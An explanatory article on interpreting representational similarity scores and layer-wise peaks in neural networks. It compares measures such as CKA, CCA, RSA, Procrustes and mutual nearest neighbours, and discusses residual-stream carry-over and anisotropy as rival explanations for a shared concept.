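# Does representational similarity show a shared concept? How to judge similarity scores and layer peaks in neural networks

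## What is compared, and what "a shared concept" claims

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural networks, or two parts of one network, have similar internal responses to the same inputs. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience measure it to find out whether separately trained models learn the same things, and at what depth in a model a particular understanding forms. The scores are easy to compute, but it is harder to establish what they are evidence for, and the answer depends on which claim the researcher wants them to support.

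A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and the list it outputs for a given input is called its activation (also a representation or hidden state). *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes the usual way to prepare activations for comparison. Researchers run N inputs through the network, record the activation of each at one layer, and stack the results into a matrix with one row per input and one column per dimension. For example, a thousand sentences and a layer 4,096 numbers wide give a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix. A similarity measure takes two such matrices, with rows in matching order, and returns a single number. The matrices may come from two models, from two layers of one model, or from one layer run on sentences in two languages. In the last case, each row of the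 second matrix corresponds to a translation of the sentence in the same row of the first.

Most of the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token as a "residual stream". Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each token has its own stream, so a researcher who wants one vector per sentence has to choose, and often takes the last token's.

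### From a peak to a shared concept

Researchers typically compute a score at every layer, plot the scores against depth and look for the highest point of this similarity profile. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared two Google language models of different sizes, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On a correlation-based measure, layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger matched best, at 0.73, and neighbouring middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that models trained on different languages also agree most in their middle layers. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that, within single models, similarity between translated sentences peaks in the middle layers.

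*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, suggests from curves of this shape that the first and last layers handle language-specific processing while intermediate layers hold more conceptual representations. That may well be right. Wu and colleagues had more evidence than the raw curve, because they subtracted the similarity of unrelated sentences and also intervened on the activations. But the curve alone does not settle the interpretation, and even the location of the peak can depend on the similarity measure. When *Semantic Convergence* switched to the average correlation between activations, the highest score moved to layers 22 and 39, close to the end of both models.

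Developers rely partly on similarity scores and layer peaks to choose the layers where they monitor a model, steer its behaviour or edit what it has learned. If something other than a shared concept causes a peak, they may choose the wrong layer.

### Five things "shared" can mean

Suppose A and B are two sets of activations for the same thousand sentences. A researcher who reports that A and B share the concept "is an animal" could be making any of five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

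1. Both contain the information. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on activations, can tell animal sentences from the rest using A, and a second probe can do so using B. The claim fails if no probe of the agreed kind beats chance on one side. The kind has to be agreed because, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out, a failed decoder leaves open that the information is present in some other format.
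2. Both have the same geometry. A and B place the thousand sentences in the same arrangement, possibly rotated. Sentences that lie close together in A and far apart in B count against this, and no rotation can repair the mismatch, since rotation leaves distances alone. If A and B agree no better than they do after someone shuffles the rows of one, the claim is dead.
3. Both use the same coordinates. The direction that marks "animal" in A marks it in B as well, so a probe fitted on A works on B unchanged. The claim fails if the transferred probe drops to chance where a freshly fitted one succeeds.
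4. Both systems use the information in the same way. To refute this, a researcher has to intervene: erase or replace the animal information on each side and watch the outputs. If the answers change in one system and stay put in the other, the use differs.
5. The layers at the peak do the work. They compute whether the sentence is about an animal, where the alternative is that they pass along what earlier layers computed. The claim fails if the finished result is already present and effective well before the peak, or if disabling the peak layers leaves the computation intact.

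Networks can represent the same information with different geometries. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can draw its internal boundaries for this function in several ways, which produce different similarity structures even though the final answers are the same. Networks with the same geometry can also use different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no preferred axes, since rotating it together with every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is thus no particular reason to expect two separately trained transformers to use the same directions, and a probe's failure to transfer between them is weak evidence against shared geometry.

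The order reflects how much a researcher has to show, but a claim that requires more evidence does not always imply the ones that require less. For example, two models could use a property in the same way but represent it in rotated coordinates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) allows for this by letting the analyst rotate a network's activations before matching them to the steps of an algorithm.

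Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction between containing information and using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Harding, on which a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the information in that pattern to perform its task. Baker and colleagues distinguish three senses of "representation" in science: a state that carries information, a state whose information is useful or in a usable format, and a state that the system uses. They place linear probes and comparisons of similarity structure in the second group. On their account, then, a similarity score can at best show that two systems hold information in a form that both could use.

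In practice, models may hold much information that they don't use. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, and the probes carried over to other models with 66% accuracy. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% of answers under one protocol and 5.5% under another. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the probes did only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%) and so had found little to remove.

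### A score for the space and a score for a concept

All five claims concern a particular property. The usual score covers every dimension at once, and the two can come apart badly.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to classify its inputs on two unrelated features, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (highly nonlinear). The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. The network looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look especially similar to each other. A high similarity score between two networks trained on both features would therefore mostly reflect the easy one, and a low score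 between two networks would not show that they compute different things.

In language models, the relevant part of the space can be tiny. *Talking Heads* traced one mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to a three-dimensional subspace of a residual stream with hundreds of dimensions. If two models differed completely in those three dimensions and agreed in the rest, a similarity score for the whole stream would barely drop.

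Researchers can measure a concept more directly. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) took the directions for "apple" and "orange" from text and compared them with a model's activations for 100 pictures of each fruit. Matching pairs scored significantly higher than mismatched ones at every layer of two models, though the gap narrowed considerably in the middle layers. Because the text directions were applied to image activations unchanged, this is evidence for shared coordinates as well as shared information. With only two fruits, colour might explain the result as well as the kind of fruit does.

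### How much a peak is worth

Similarity is worth taking seriously because independently trained systems rarely agree in detail without a common cause. Two networks that start from different random weights could arrange a thousand sentences in an enormous number of ways, so if they agree on which sentences lie close together, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies this reasoning to the finding that networks arrive at similar representations even when they are trained on different image collections, with different objectives, or one on images and the other on text. The similarity grows with size and performance. If the pattern is general, the internal structure of these networks may mostly reflect the structure of the data.

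However, the common cause need not be the concept the researcher has in mind. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that separate systems may converge because the easiest features dominate all of them, whatever else they compute, or because there are real constraints on the solutions that learning can reach. Architecture is another possible cause. Usama and Chang found that randomly initialised copies of language models resembled each other more than the trained models did, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score that usually runs from 0 to 1. The untrained models' high score cannot come from a learned concept. The exact gap deserves some caution, because the paper's scores for trained models vary widely with the layers, questions and models chosen, from 0 for the tokens' starting vectors to 0.96 for one group of models on hard questions.

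Bayes' rule gives a way to keep count:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{peak} \mid \text{shared})}{P(\text{peak} \mid \text{not shared})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a peak has probability 0.9 if the concept is shared and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio is then 1.5, and someone who began at even odds should now be 60% confident that the concept is shared. Raising the first probability to 1 would increase the ratio only to 1.67. Lowering the second can increase it much more. At 0.3 the ratio would be 3, giving 75% confidence, and at 0.09 it would be 10, giving about 91%.

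That number is an average over rival explanations, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand:

$$P(\text{peak} \mid \text{not shared}) = \sum_i P(\text{peak} \mid \text{rival}_i)\, P(\text{rival}_i \mid \text{not shared})$$

A control helps by making the evidence more specific. If architecture is the true cause, a peak that survives comparison with untrained networks is less likely than a peak of any kind, so the architecture term in the sum shrinks. A control adds no support for a shared concept if the result would be just as likely to pass it under every rival explanation.

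The likelihood ratio also depends on which of the five claims "shared" stands for. If it means that two models use the information in the same way, one rival explanation is that they have the same geometry but use it differently. A peak is just as probable under that explanation as under shared use, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. More similarity scores of the same kind will not raise it. That requires a different kind of evidence, such as an intervention.

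### Why layers of one model resemble each other anyway

Inside a single model one rival is almost always present, and it comes from the wiring. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a transformer layer as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and $m_l$ is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. The old vector goes into the new one whole.

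Let the starting vector have length 1, and let each layer add an update of length 0.1 at right angles to everything before it. After $n$ layers the stream has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.01n}$, and its cosine similarity with the start (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.01n}$. This is 0.995 after one layer, about 0.95 after ten and still 0.75 after eighty. For two layers $m < n$ the cosine is $\sqrt{(1 + 0.01m)/(1 + 0.01n)}$, so it falls as either layer moves away from the other. This profile does not depend on the content of the updates, which could be noise or could each add a concept that the stream did not have before.

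Carry-over also complicates comparisons between models. If two models' representations become similar at layer 8, they can stay similar through layers 9, 10 and 11 even if those layers do nothing to produce the similarity. A broad plateau of high scores is then closer to one finding than to a separate finding for each layer.

Real models fit the example in part. *Deja Vu* (2023) measured Meta's OPT language models and found that the cosine between a layer's input and its update was close to 0. The cosine between the input and the output was close to 1, because the input vector was much longer than the update. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) found that similarity rose as layers got closer together in an image transformer, but layers far apart were almost orthogonal. The first layer can break the pattern. In GPT-2, according to *Uncovering hidden geometry in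 Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), the average vector grows almost elevenfold between layer 0 and layer 1, and layer 0 has a cosine near zero with every later layer. An orthogonal update of that size would leave a cosine of about 0.09 between layers 0 and 1, so their low similarity is still consistent with the example's arithmetic.

Updates are not always orthogonal to the stream, either. In Llama 3.1 70B, a large Meta model, Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the first half partly erase what is in the stream, while layers in the second half strengthen it and add much less relative to the stream's length. How much two layers resemble each other by inheritance should therefore be measured in the model being studied.

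High similarity between neighbouring layers can also mislead about which layers matter. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels some layers "idle" because their cosine with the next layer exceeds 0.95, and uses the labels to guide fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. But an orthogonal update a third as long as the stream still leaves a cosine of about 0.95, so a layer can add much that is new despite a high cosine. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work that removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a general-knowledge test, so some of these layers may be dispensable for some purposes. However, the same removal hurt performance in mathematics, and in their own experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a late layer disturbed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early one.

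## Choosing a measure: what each one ignores

Klabunde and colleagues survey more than fifty similarity measures, including cosine similarity. The measures differ mainly in what they ignore. A measure is invariant to a transformation, such as a rotation, if applying that transformation to either set of activations leaves the score unchanged. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which differences between the two sets to ignore.

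### Six measures and their blind spots

Let X and Y be two activation matrices with n rows each, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the activations for input i. The most direct approach is to take the cosine similarity of each pair and average over the inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two activations point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. The calculation requires X and Y to have the same width, and it treats each coordinate of X as the counterpart of the same-numbered coordinate of Y. Klabunde and colleagues point out that even a cosine of 0.95 leaves an angle of 18 degrees.

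Linear CKA avoids matching coordinates by first comparing the inputs with one another inside each set. The researcher subtracts the average row from every row of X, does the same for Y (this is the centring), and computes $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, so a thousand sentences give a table of a million similarities. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

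$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes CKA as one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

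Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, follows the same plan but lets the researcher choose two measures. The first fills in a table of similarities between inputs for each representation. The second compares the n(n−1)/2 entries below the diagonal of one table with those of the other. The original version used Pearson correlation for the tables and Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order, for the comparison. If the tables use Euclidean distance instead, RSA ignores rotations, rescaling and shifts.

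The original version of RSA is sensitive to rotations because it uses Pearson correlation, which subtracts from each activation its own average over coordinates. A rotation can change that average. For example, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) have a Pearson correlation of −0.5, but rotating both by 45 degrees in their common plane changes it to 0. Adding (1,0,0) to both original vectors raises the correlation to 0.5, so a shared shift can also change it, unless the shift is equal in every coordinate. Klabunde and colleagues inconsistently list the original RSA as affected by rotation but Pearson correlation as unaffected. The example supports their entry for RSA.

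Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts from a weighted sum of X's dimensions and a weighted sum of Y's dimensions, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w_X,\,w_Y}\ \text{corr}(Xw_X,\;Yw_Y)$$

Each later pair of sums must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the correlations $\rho_i$ or of their squares. Rotating, stretching or shearing X with any invertible linear map doesn't change the score, because the weights can compensate. SVCCA is a variant that applies CCA after discarding low-variance directions. It usually keeps enough principal components (the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most) to cover 99% of the variance.

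Procrustes distance is the mismatch left over after the best possible rotation Q:

$$\min_{Q}\ \|XQ-Y\|_F$$

A distance of zero means the two sets match perfectly after rotation. The best rotation can be computed exactly as $Q = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. $Q$ is an explicit map from one set to the other, so researchers can test it on new inputs. The raw distance depends on the scale and average of the activations, so researchers often centre and normalise both sets first.

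Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only each input's closest companions. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of k inputs nearest to input i in X, then

$$\text{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Jaccard similarity is closely related to mKNN, but it divides the overlap between the two neighbour sets by the number of inputs that appear in either set. If an input keeps five of its ten neighbours, mKNN gives 0.5 and Jaccard gives 5/15, or 0.33, so the two scores are not interchangeable. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid called CKNNA, which restricts the sums in CKA to pairs of inputs that are mutual nearest neighbours in both X and Y.

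The table shows whether each score changes when you transform one representation and leave the other alone. "Yes" means the score stays the same. The last column covers changes that make distances between inputs larger or smaller but keep them in the same order.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Shift of the mean | Order-preserving change of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
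| Paired cosine | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RSA (Pearson, Spearman) | no | yes | no | only if equal in every coordinate | yes, for correlation distances |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same subspace survives | yes | no |
| Procrustes, raw | yes | no | no | no | no |
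| Procrustes, centred and normalised | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| mKNN (Euclidean neighbours) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| mKNN (cosine neighbours) | yes | yes | no | no | yes, for cosine distances |

The column for shifts matters a great deal in language models, whose activations tend to share a large common offset.

### A quarter turn

Suppose four inputs have activations (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) in X, and that in Y these are rotated by 90 degrees to (0,1), (−1,0), (0,−1) and (1,0). Each input's activations in X and Y are at right angles, so the cosine similarity of every pair is 0.

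Both sets have a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing. In both, an input has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0 with its two neighbours on the circle and −1 with the opposite input. K and L are therefore identical, and CKA is 1. The formula with $X^\top X$ gives the same answer, since $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$ is 8 and each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{8}$.

Suppose the first input is a sentence about an animal and the third is a sentence about a rock. In X, the first coordinate separates them, at 1 and −1. A probe that reads the first coordinate of Y gets 0 for both and can't tell them apart, but a new probe that reads the second coordinate can. So the cosine of 0 doesn't show that the concept is absent from Y. The CKA of 1 also doesn't show that the same direction separates the inputs in both X and Y. If Y were X rotated by 180 degrees, CKA would still be 1, but the old probe would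 label the animal a rock and the rock an animal.

Paired cosine can also be higher than CKA. Suppose X keeps its four points and Y is a copy of X stretched tenfold along the second axis, with points at (1,0), (0,10), (−1,0) and (0,−10). Every paired cosine is 1, because the stretch doesn't change the direction of any of these points. CKA falls to about 0.71, because the second axis now dominates the distances in Y. CCA is 1, as it was after the rotation.

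### When rotation should not count

Ignoring rotation is usually right when comparing two separately trained models. Elhage and colleagues argued that the axes of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about training. If a network's initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, rotating its activations by a fixed amount doesn't change how likely training is to follow any given course. Two runs could then learn the same thing in different orientations, and a paired cosine between them would mostly measure that arbitrary difference in orientation.

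Axes are not always arbitrary. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations built so that each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these axes would destroy their meaning. They also note that models such as BERT, an early Google language model, have a few dimensions with much higher mean and variance than the rest. But these may not match another model's unusual dimensions.

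Inside a single model, rotation often matters because later layers multiply the residual stream by fixed weights and so respond to particular directions. Suppose the four points of X are English sentences at layer 15 and the turned points are their French translations at the same layer. A component at layer 20 that reads the first coordinate would detect the animal in English and miss it in French. The model might have another component for French, or might turn the French activations back before reading them. Neither is the same as having one shared concept that later layers read in the same way, but CKA is 1 in all of these cases.

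Comparing two depths of one model raises a similar problem. The layers in between can only add to the stream, so to turn (1,0) into (0,1) they have to add (−1,1), a vector about 1.4 times as long as the original. This changes the stream substantially, but the CKA score would be the same as if nothing had changed.

Researchers can combine both approaches by fitting a Procrustes rotation and then taking paired cosines. Klabunde and colleagues call this aligned cosine similarity. In the example, it rises from 0 before alignment to 1 afterwards, which shows that the arrangement is shared but the coordinates differ. With high-dimensional activations, a flexible enough fit will find a good match by chance, so researchers should fit the rotation on some inputs and test it on others.

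### The case against ignoring every linear map

CCA ignores not only rotations but all invertible linear maps. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by that matrix's inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. An early paper on SVCCA by Raghu and colleagues took this as grounds for ignoring all such maps. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed and proposed CKA as an alternative for comparing networks. Linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976.

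Their first objection is a theorem about measures that ignore invertible linear maps. Suppose X and Y have at least as many dimensions as inputs, and the activation vectors in each are linearly independent. Then some invertible matrix A satisfies XA = Y, so such a measure must give X and Y the same score against any third set of activations Z, however different X and Y are. A thousand sentences at a layer 4,096 numbers wide would normally meet this condition. CCA would then find perfect correlations between any two such layers, and between either layer and a matrix of random numbers. For very wide layers, such a measure can need more examples than the network was trained on, which Kornblith and colleagues consider odd.

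They also argue that the size of a direction carries information. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components. CCA discards this information. To show the difference, they write both measures in terms of principal components. Let $u_i^X$ be the unit vector of the inputs' positions along the i-th component of X, and let $\lambda_i^X$ be proportional to the variance along it. With $p_X$ as the width of the narrower set, the squared version of CCA and linear CKA are

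$$\text{CCA}^2=\frac{1}{p_X}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

CKA is thus a form of CCA that weights directions by their variance. For example, two networks might each have two directions, one with a tenth of the variance of the other. If the networks share the larger direction and their smaller ones are uncorrelated, CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99, while the squared version of CCA is 0.5.

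Whether 0.99 is the better answer depends on where the concept of interest lies. If it lies in the small direction, it barely affects CKA. This explains how the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard feature could look so much like networks trained on the easy feature alone. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, shared only about ten dimensions in the layer before the output, one for each class. Klabunde and colleagues report that when Ding and colleagues removed principal components from a model's activations, CKA still indicated high similarity after the model's accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent.

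To compare measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer architecture from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, and counted the match as correct if the two layers were at the same position. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would be correct about 11% of the time. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, and linear regression from one layer to the other 45.4%. CCA was correct 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on whether they averaged the correlations or their squares, and SVCCA 9.9% or 15.1%.

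The result is less clear for transformers. All the measures did well on the same test with twelve-sublayer translation models and 75,804 tokens, and their ranking depended on where in the sublayer the researchers took the activations. At one point in the sublayer, linear CKA scored 95.6% and the squared version of CCA 87.8%. In the residual stream, which most work on language models uses, CCA scored 95.2% and linear CKA only 73.6%. CCA can therefore work well when there are far more inputs than dimensions. But a measure does well on this test by recognising depth. Layers at the same position share much besides concepts, so passing the test does not show that a measure tracks any particular concept.

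The argument for ignoring linear maps is stronger for a model's last layer. A language model computes the probability of each next token from the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. Multiplying the activations by A, and adjusting the token vectors to compensate, leaves every probability unchanged. The stretched copy above could therefore come from a model that assigns exactly the same probabilities as the original, even though the CKA is 0.71. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) builds on a converse theorem. If two models with final layers of the same width assign identical probabilities on all inputs, and their activations and token vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map relates their final activations.

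Real models never agree exactly, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when they agree only approximately. Language models normally learn by reducing a quantity equivalent to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Nielsen and colleagues cite constructions in which two models are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, but no linear map brings their final activations close together. This can happen because large changes to the probabilities of very rare tokens barely affect the divergence. If the models' logits, the raw scores they convert into probabilities, are close, then their final activations are guaranteed to be similar up to a linear map. These results cover only the last layer, so they help little in interpreting a similarity peak in the middle of a model.

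### Why measures disagree

Different measures can give substantially different results for the same pair of models, and none has proved best so far. Klabunde and colleagues summarise ReSi, a benchmark with implementations of 24 measures and six tests on vision, language and graph models. Some tests check whether similarity scores track differences in the models' outputs, and others check whether the scores can separate models with a known difference, such as having been trained on random labels. No measure did well on every test in every domain. Earlier studies had found that Procrustes distance tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA or a weighted form of CCA, but its results on ReSi depended strongly on how the researchers normalised the activations.

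Measures with the same name can differ in important ways. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, needed twelve names to distinguish the versions of CKA in five code packages. Some versions replace the dot product with a function that gives more weight to small distances. Others correct for bias in small samples, or report the angle whose cosine is CKA, so that 0.9 becomes 0.45 (in radians). The versions gave widely different scores on the same data, and no simple conversion reconciled them. The datasets were artificial and had only 40 examples each, and the bias corrections should matter less with more inputs. But the choice of version can matter in larger studies too. In the image-network test, Kornblith and colleagues tried a version of CKA with an adjustable weight on small distances, and changing that weight moved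 its accuracy from 80.6% to 99.1%.

When two measures disagree, the cause can often be identified. Suppose two models both place 500 sentences about animals in one tight cluster and 500 other sentences in another, far away, but arrange the sentences inside each cluster in unrelated ways. CKA would be close to 1, because the large distances between clusters dominate the score. With k = 10, mKNN would be about 0.02, because each sentence's neighbours are effectively a random draw from the 499 others in its cluster. Someone who saw only the mKNN score might conclude that the models had almost nothing in common, although both encode "is an animal" perfectly. If the models instead agreed on every small neighbourhood but placed the neighbourhoods differently relative to one another, mKNN would be high and CKA could be low.

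Two measures that ignore different things are therefore more useful than two similar ones. High CKA with a low paired cosine suggests a rotation. High CCA with low CKA suggests that both representations contain the same directions at different strengths, provided there are many more inputs than dimensions. After *Semantic Convergence* changed its measure, the peak moved towards the end of both Gemma models. The sensible next step would have been to ask which of the two measures ignored something that mattered.

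### Which measure bears on which claim

1. Both sides contain the information. Probes remain the direct test. CCA is the closest of the similarity measures, because an invertible linear map leaves intact whatever a linear probe could read. A high score suggests that a property readable from one side is readable from the other, but it gives no assurance that either side encodes the property at all.
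2. Both sides have the same geometry. CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distances are suited to the overall arrangement, and mKNN to local neighbourhoods. It is worth reporting one of each kind.
3. Both sides use the same coordinates. The researcher needs a measure that rotation does change, such as paired cosine after subtracting each side's average activation. For a specific concept, a transferred probe is better still.
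4. Both sides use the information in the same way. Similarity scores cannot replace an intervention here. Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar activations, and that a high similarity score can conceal a difference in behaviour if the measure ignores the wrong transformations.
5. The layers at the peak do the work. Comparing the stream before and after a layer, with a measure that is sensitive to rotation, can show how much the layer changed it. Whether the change mattered for the concept is again a question for interventions.

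## Removing the direction that all activations share

Unrelated sentences often have very similar activations. *GPT-2's Anisotropic Antics*, a blog post by kosti, compares GPT-2's activations for a sentence about evolution and one about cooking mushrooms, averaged over each sentence's tokens. Their cosine similarity was above 0.96 at most layers and reached 0.998 at the last. Replacing the first sentence with the string "abcdef" raised the scores.

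Even unrelated concepts can have high similarity scores because activations tend to point in a common direction, a property called anisotropy. If evolution and mushrooms score 0.96, a score of 0.97 for a sentence and its translation is hardly evidence of a shared concept. Anisotropy also varies between layers, so it alone can create a similarity peak.

### A peak with no shared content

Suppose the activation for input i at some layer is

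$$h_i = \mu + \epsilon_i$$

where $\mu$ is an offset that is the same for every input, and $\epsilon_i$ is everything particular to input i, with an average of zero. The usual name for $\epsilon_i$ is noise, although it includes whatever the model has encoded about the input's meaning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to $\mu$. The dot product of two unrelated activations is then about $\|\mu\|^2$, and the squared length of each is about $\|\mu\|^2$ plus the average squared length of the noise. Their expected cosine is therefore

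$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(h_i,h_j)]\approx\frac{1}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

If r is 4 in an early layer, 0.25 in a middle layer and 4 again in a late one, the cosines are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. They peak clearly in the middle layer, even though the inputs have nothing in common. The peak occurs only because the offset there is large compared with the rest of the activation.

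An offset can also make two sets of activations, X and Y, look similar when they encode different things. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, and the first is always 10. The second marks one property in X and an unrelated property in Y. Over four inputs, its values are a = (1, 1, −1, −1) in X and b = (1, −1, 1, −1) in Y. The paired cosines are 1, 99/101, 99/101 and 1, which average 0.99. Subtracting each set's average removes the first coordinate and leaves only a and b. Their dot product is 0, so CKA is also 0.

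CKA gives this answer only because its definition includes centring. Without centring, the offset contributes 400 to $Y^\top X$ and the two properties contribute nothing, so the score is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. Anyone who reports CKA should therefore say whether the activations were centred.

### How strong the offset is in real models

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, introduced the measure of anisotropy that most later work uses, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in different contexts. In GPT-2, this average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to nearly 1 at layer 12. BERT and ELMo (an older, non-transformer model) were also anisotropic, generally more so in higher layers.

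In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine between random tokens. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, so they averaged each term separately over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They tested four early language models, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. In the two most anisotropic layers of each model, three or fewer dimensions accounted for over 80% of the average cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.6%.

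A dimension can dominate cosine similarity in two ways. If its value is large and nearly constant, it raises every score by a similar amount. If its value varies a lot between inputs, it also determines which pairs score highest. Timkey and van Schijndel found both. When they dropped one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only about 5% of the variance in the old ones, so the two sets of scores would rank pairs very differently.

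These dimensions affected the models' predictions much less than they affected cosine similarity. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted probabilities, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. Their values often depended on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. Between layers 2 and 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

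The same study's layer-by-layer figures show that similarity can peak at a particular layer even for unrelated tokens. In BERT, the average cosine similarity of random token pairs rises from 0.07 before the first layer to 0.38 at layer 6, dips, reaches 0.51 at layer 11 and falls to 0.37 at layer 12.

Newer models are no less anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied 21 models, including recent ones from the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families. Random pairs had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where the paper's measures of sharing between languages peaked.

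How anisotropy changes with depth differs between models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that similarity in most of its Llama models was fairly stable in the central layers and rose towards the end. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) found that in CodeLlama, a version of Llama for programming, the random-pair cosine was lowest around the middle, at 0.74. The offset in CodeLlama would therefore push a raw profile towards a trough in the middle. Researchers have to measure the offset in the model they are studying.

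Researchers also have to measure the similarity between unrelated inputs on the same kind of vector they are studying. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a language model that compresses the text so far into a running state. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.9999 for the final states but 0.453 for the averaged token outputs.

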